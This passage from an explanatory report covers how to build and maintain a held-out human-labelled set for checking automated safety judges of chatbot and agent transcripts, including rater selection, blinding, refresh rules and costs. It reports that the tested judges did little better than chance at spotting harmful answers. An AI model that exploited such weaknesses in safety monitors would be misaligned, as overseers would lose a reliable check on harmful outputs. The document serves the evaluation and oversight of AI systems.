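*A Coin Flip for Safety* gives more direct evidence about harm. It tested four safety judges on answers from four models, using samples with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. On average, the judges did only slightly better than guessing. One judge was right on 45% of one model's answers to direct requests and 58% of another's. For some kinds of harmful request, the judges were almost unanimous but wrong.

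Those figures would be better on ordinary outputs, because another judge had already flagged every answer in the study, which left out the easy refusals and filled the sample with cases that confuse judges. The human raters also looked at whether a model was trying to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work, so a judge built on another definition would score lower. All four judges are now old. The difference between tested models is the more useful finding, because it means a judge's accuracy on one system may not carry over to the next.

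### What the held-out human set should contain

For the 10,000 transcripts in the example, a reasonable held-out set would contain the 200 flagged transcripts, the 500 unflagged ones and 300 known harmful ones. The unflagged transcripts matter most, because a maintainer can't estimate misses or shared errors without labels for items that nobody disputes. If a published ranking includes several systems, each needs its own flagged and unflagged samples.

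#### Who labels, and what they see

Raters should see the transcript and the written standard, but not the judge's verdict, the system's name or the reason for including the transcript. Seeing the verdict would anchor them, and knowing that the judge had flagged the transcript would have much the same effect. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* suggests having experts label 30–50 samples, with a model drafting the labels for them to verify to save time. That may be good enough for improving a judge's prompt, but labels made this way can't be used to measure the judge's errors. Potato's *Judge Calibration*, part of a free annotation tool, has people label a sample without seeing the models' answers.

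At least three people should label each transcript. *Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents* (2026), which evaluates an automatic grader of customer conversations, used 12,980 human-labelled records, far more than any of the alignment studies above. But only one person labelled each record, so nobody can calculate how well the annotators agree. A second person's labels on even a few hundred records would have made that possible. With several annotators per transcript, a maintainer can also run the alternative annotator test.

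The files should keep each rater's answers under a permanent code, so that others can spot unusual raters without learning their names. In *The Granularity Gap*, one rater gave the same label to all 18 items shared with another rater, which would not be visible in a file containing only the majority labels.

Some transcripts need expert labelers. Gupta and colleagues found that some of the largest disagreements between people and the judge involved very technical transcripts. A chemist should decide whether a chemistry answer is dangerous, and an experienced programmer can tell whether deleting a folder was routine. Experts have no special authority on what people find acceptable, so raters for those questions should come from the groups whose views the evaluation is supposed to represent.

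If a group makes up 20% of users, there is about a 50% chance that three raters chosen at random will include nobody from it (0.8³ = 0.51). Maintainers should therefore recruit a set number of raters from each group and report each group's answers separately. Even 20 raters from one group give a margin of error of about 22 percentage points on a single transcript, so comparisons between groups should usually average over many transcripts. Organisers also need to make sure that raters aren't asking a chatbot for their answers.

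#### Who can use it

People who write the judge's prompt or train the tested system shouldn't see the held-out labels. They need a separate working set, and Chrome's 30–50 examples would serve that purpose. Once they have settled on a judge, someone else runs it once on the held-out transcripts and compares the results with the held-out labels.

The maintainer may have to send the transcripts to the company that runs the judge so that the judge can read them, but the human labels can stay in a separate file that never leaves the maintainer's computers. The maintainer can use these labels to check the judge and to correct the system's published failure rate, for example with the method Shen and colleagues designed for small human samples.

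#### When to refresh it

A new system needs new human labels because it may fail in ways the judge has never had to recognise. A major change in an existing system's behaviour, such as much longer answers or access to new tools, also requires new labels. If only the judge changes, the maintainer can run the new judge on the existing transcripts, but should also have people label a fresh random sample of the transcripts it doesn't flag.

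A change in the written standard can make old labels outdated. If a developer allows its chatbot to discuss a topic it used to refuse, some answers that were violations become acceptable. Raters should relabel the affected transcripts under the new standard, and the maintainer should keep both the old and new labels, each marked with the version of the standard that raters applied.

Mixing about 100 old transcripts into each new round also helps. If the new raters' labels differ from the earlier ones by more than raters within a round differ from each other, then part of any change in the results comes from the raters. Without the repeated transcripts, a stricter group of raters would be mistaken for a less safe system. Transcripts that leave the set can go to the people who improve the judge.

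#### What it costs

Feng and colleagues estimate that 19,500 human comparisons of chatbot answers would cost about $82,000, or $4.20 each, based on earlier studies' price per token (a word or part of a word). A cheap model could do all of them for less than $7. At $4.20 a label, the set described above would cost:

| Part | Transcripts | Labels, with three raters each | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the judge | 200 | 600 | $2,520 |
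| Random unflagged | 500 | 1,500 | $6,300 |
| Known harmful | 300 | 900 | $3,780 |
| Total | 1,000 | 3,000 | $12,600 |

The graduate students in that study spent 10.4 minutes on each hard comparison, so 3,000 labels would take 520 hours at that speed. Labeling the flagged and unflagged transcripts from each new system would add about $8,800, while the known harmful transcripts can stay in use for longer.

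Having experts review the transcripts on which raters disagree could nearly double the cost. If there are 150 such transcripts and a specialist charging $200 an hour spends 20 minutes on each, the review adds $10,000.

Length matters even more, because an agent's transcript can be many times longer than the comparisons that Feng and colleagues priced, which averaged 1,911 tokens. At the same price per token, labelling a 20,000-token transcript would cost $44, and labelling 3,000 of them would cost $132,000. Cutting steps in which nothing happens can save money. For *When Actions Go Off-Task*, an experienced annotator removed waiting and clicks on empty areas before three others labelled the rest.

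Another option is to have two people label every transcript and bring in a third only when they disagree. If they agree on 90% of the 1,000 transcripts, this takes 2,100 labels instead of 3,000. This method suits factual and expert questions, where the aim is to settle on one answer, but not questions about what people accept, because two raters who agree may both come from the majority.
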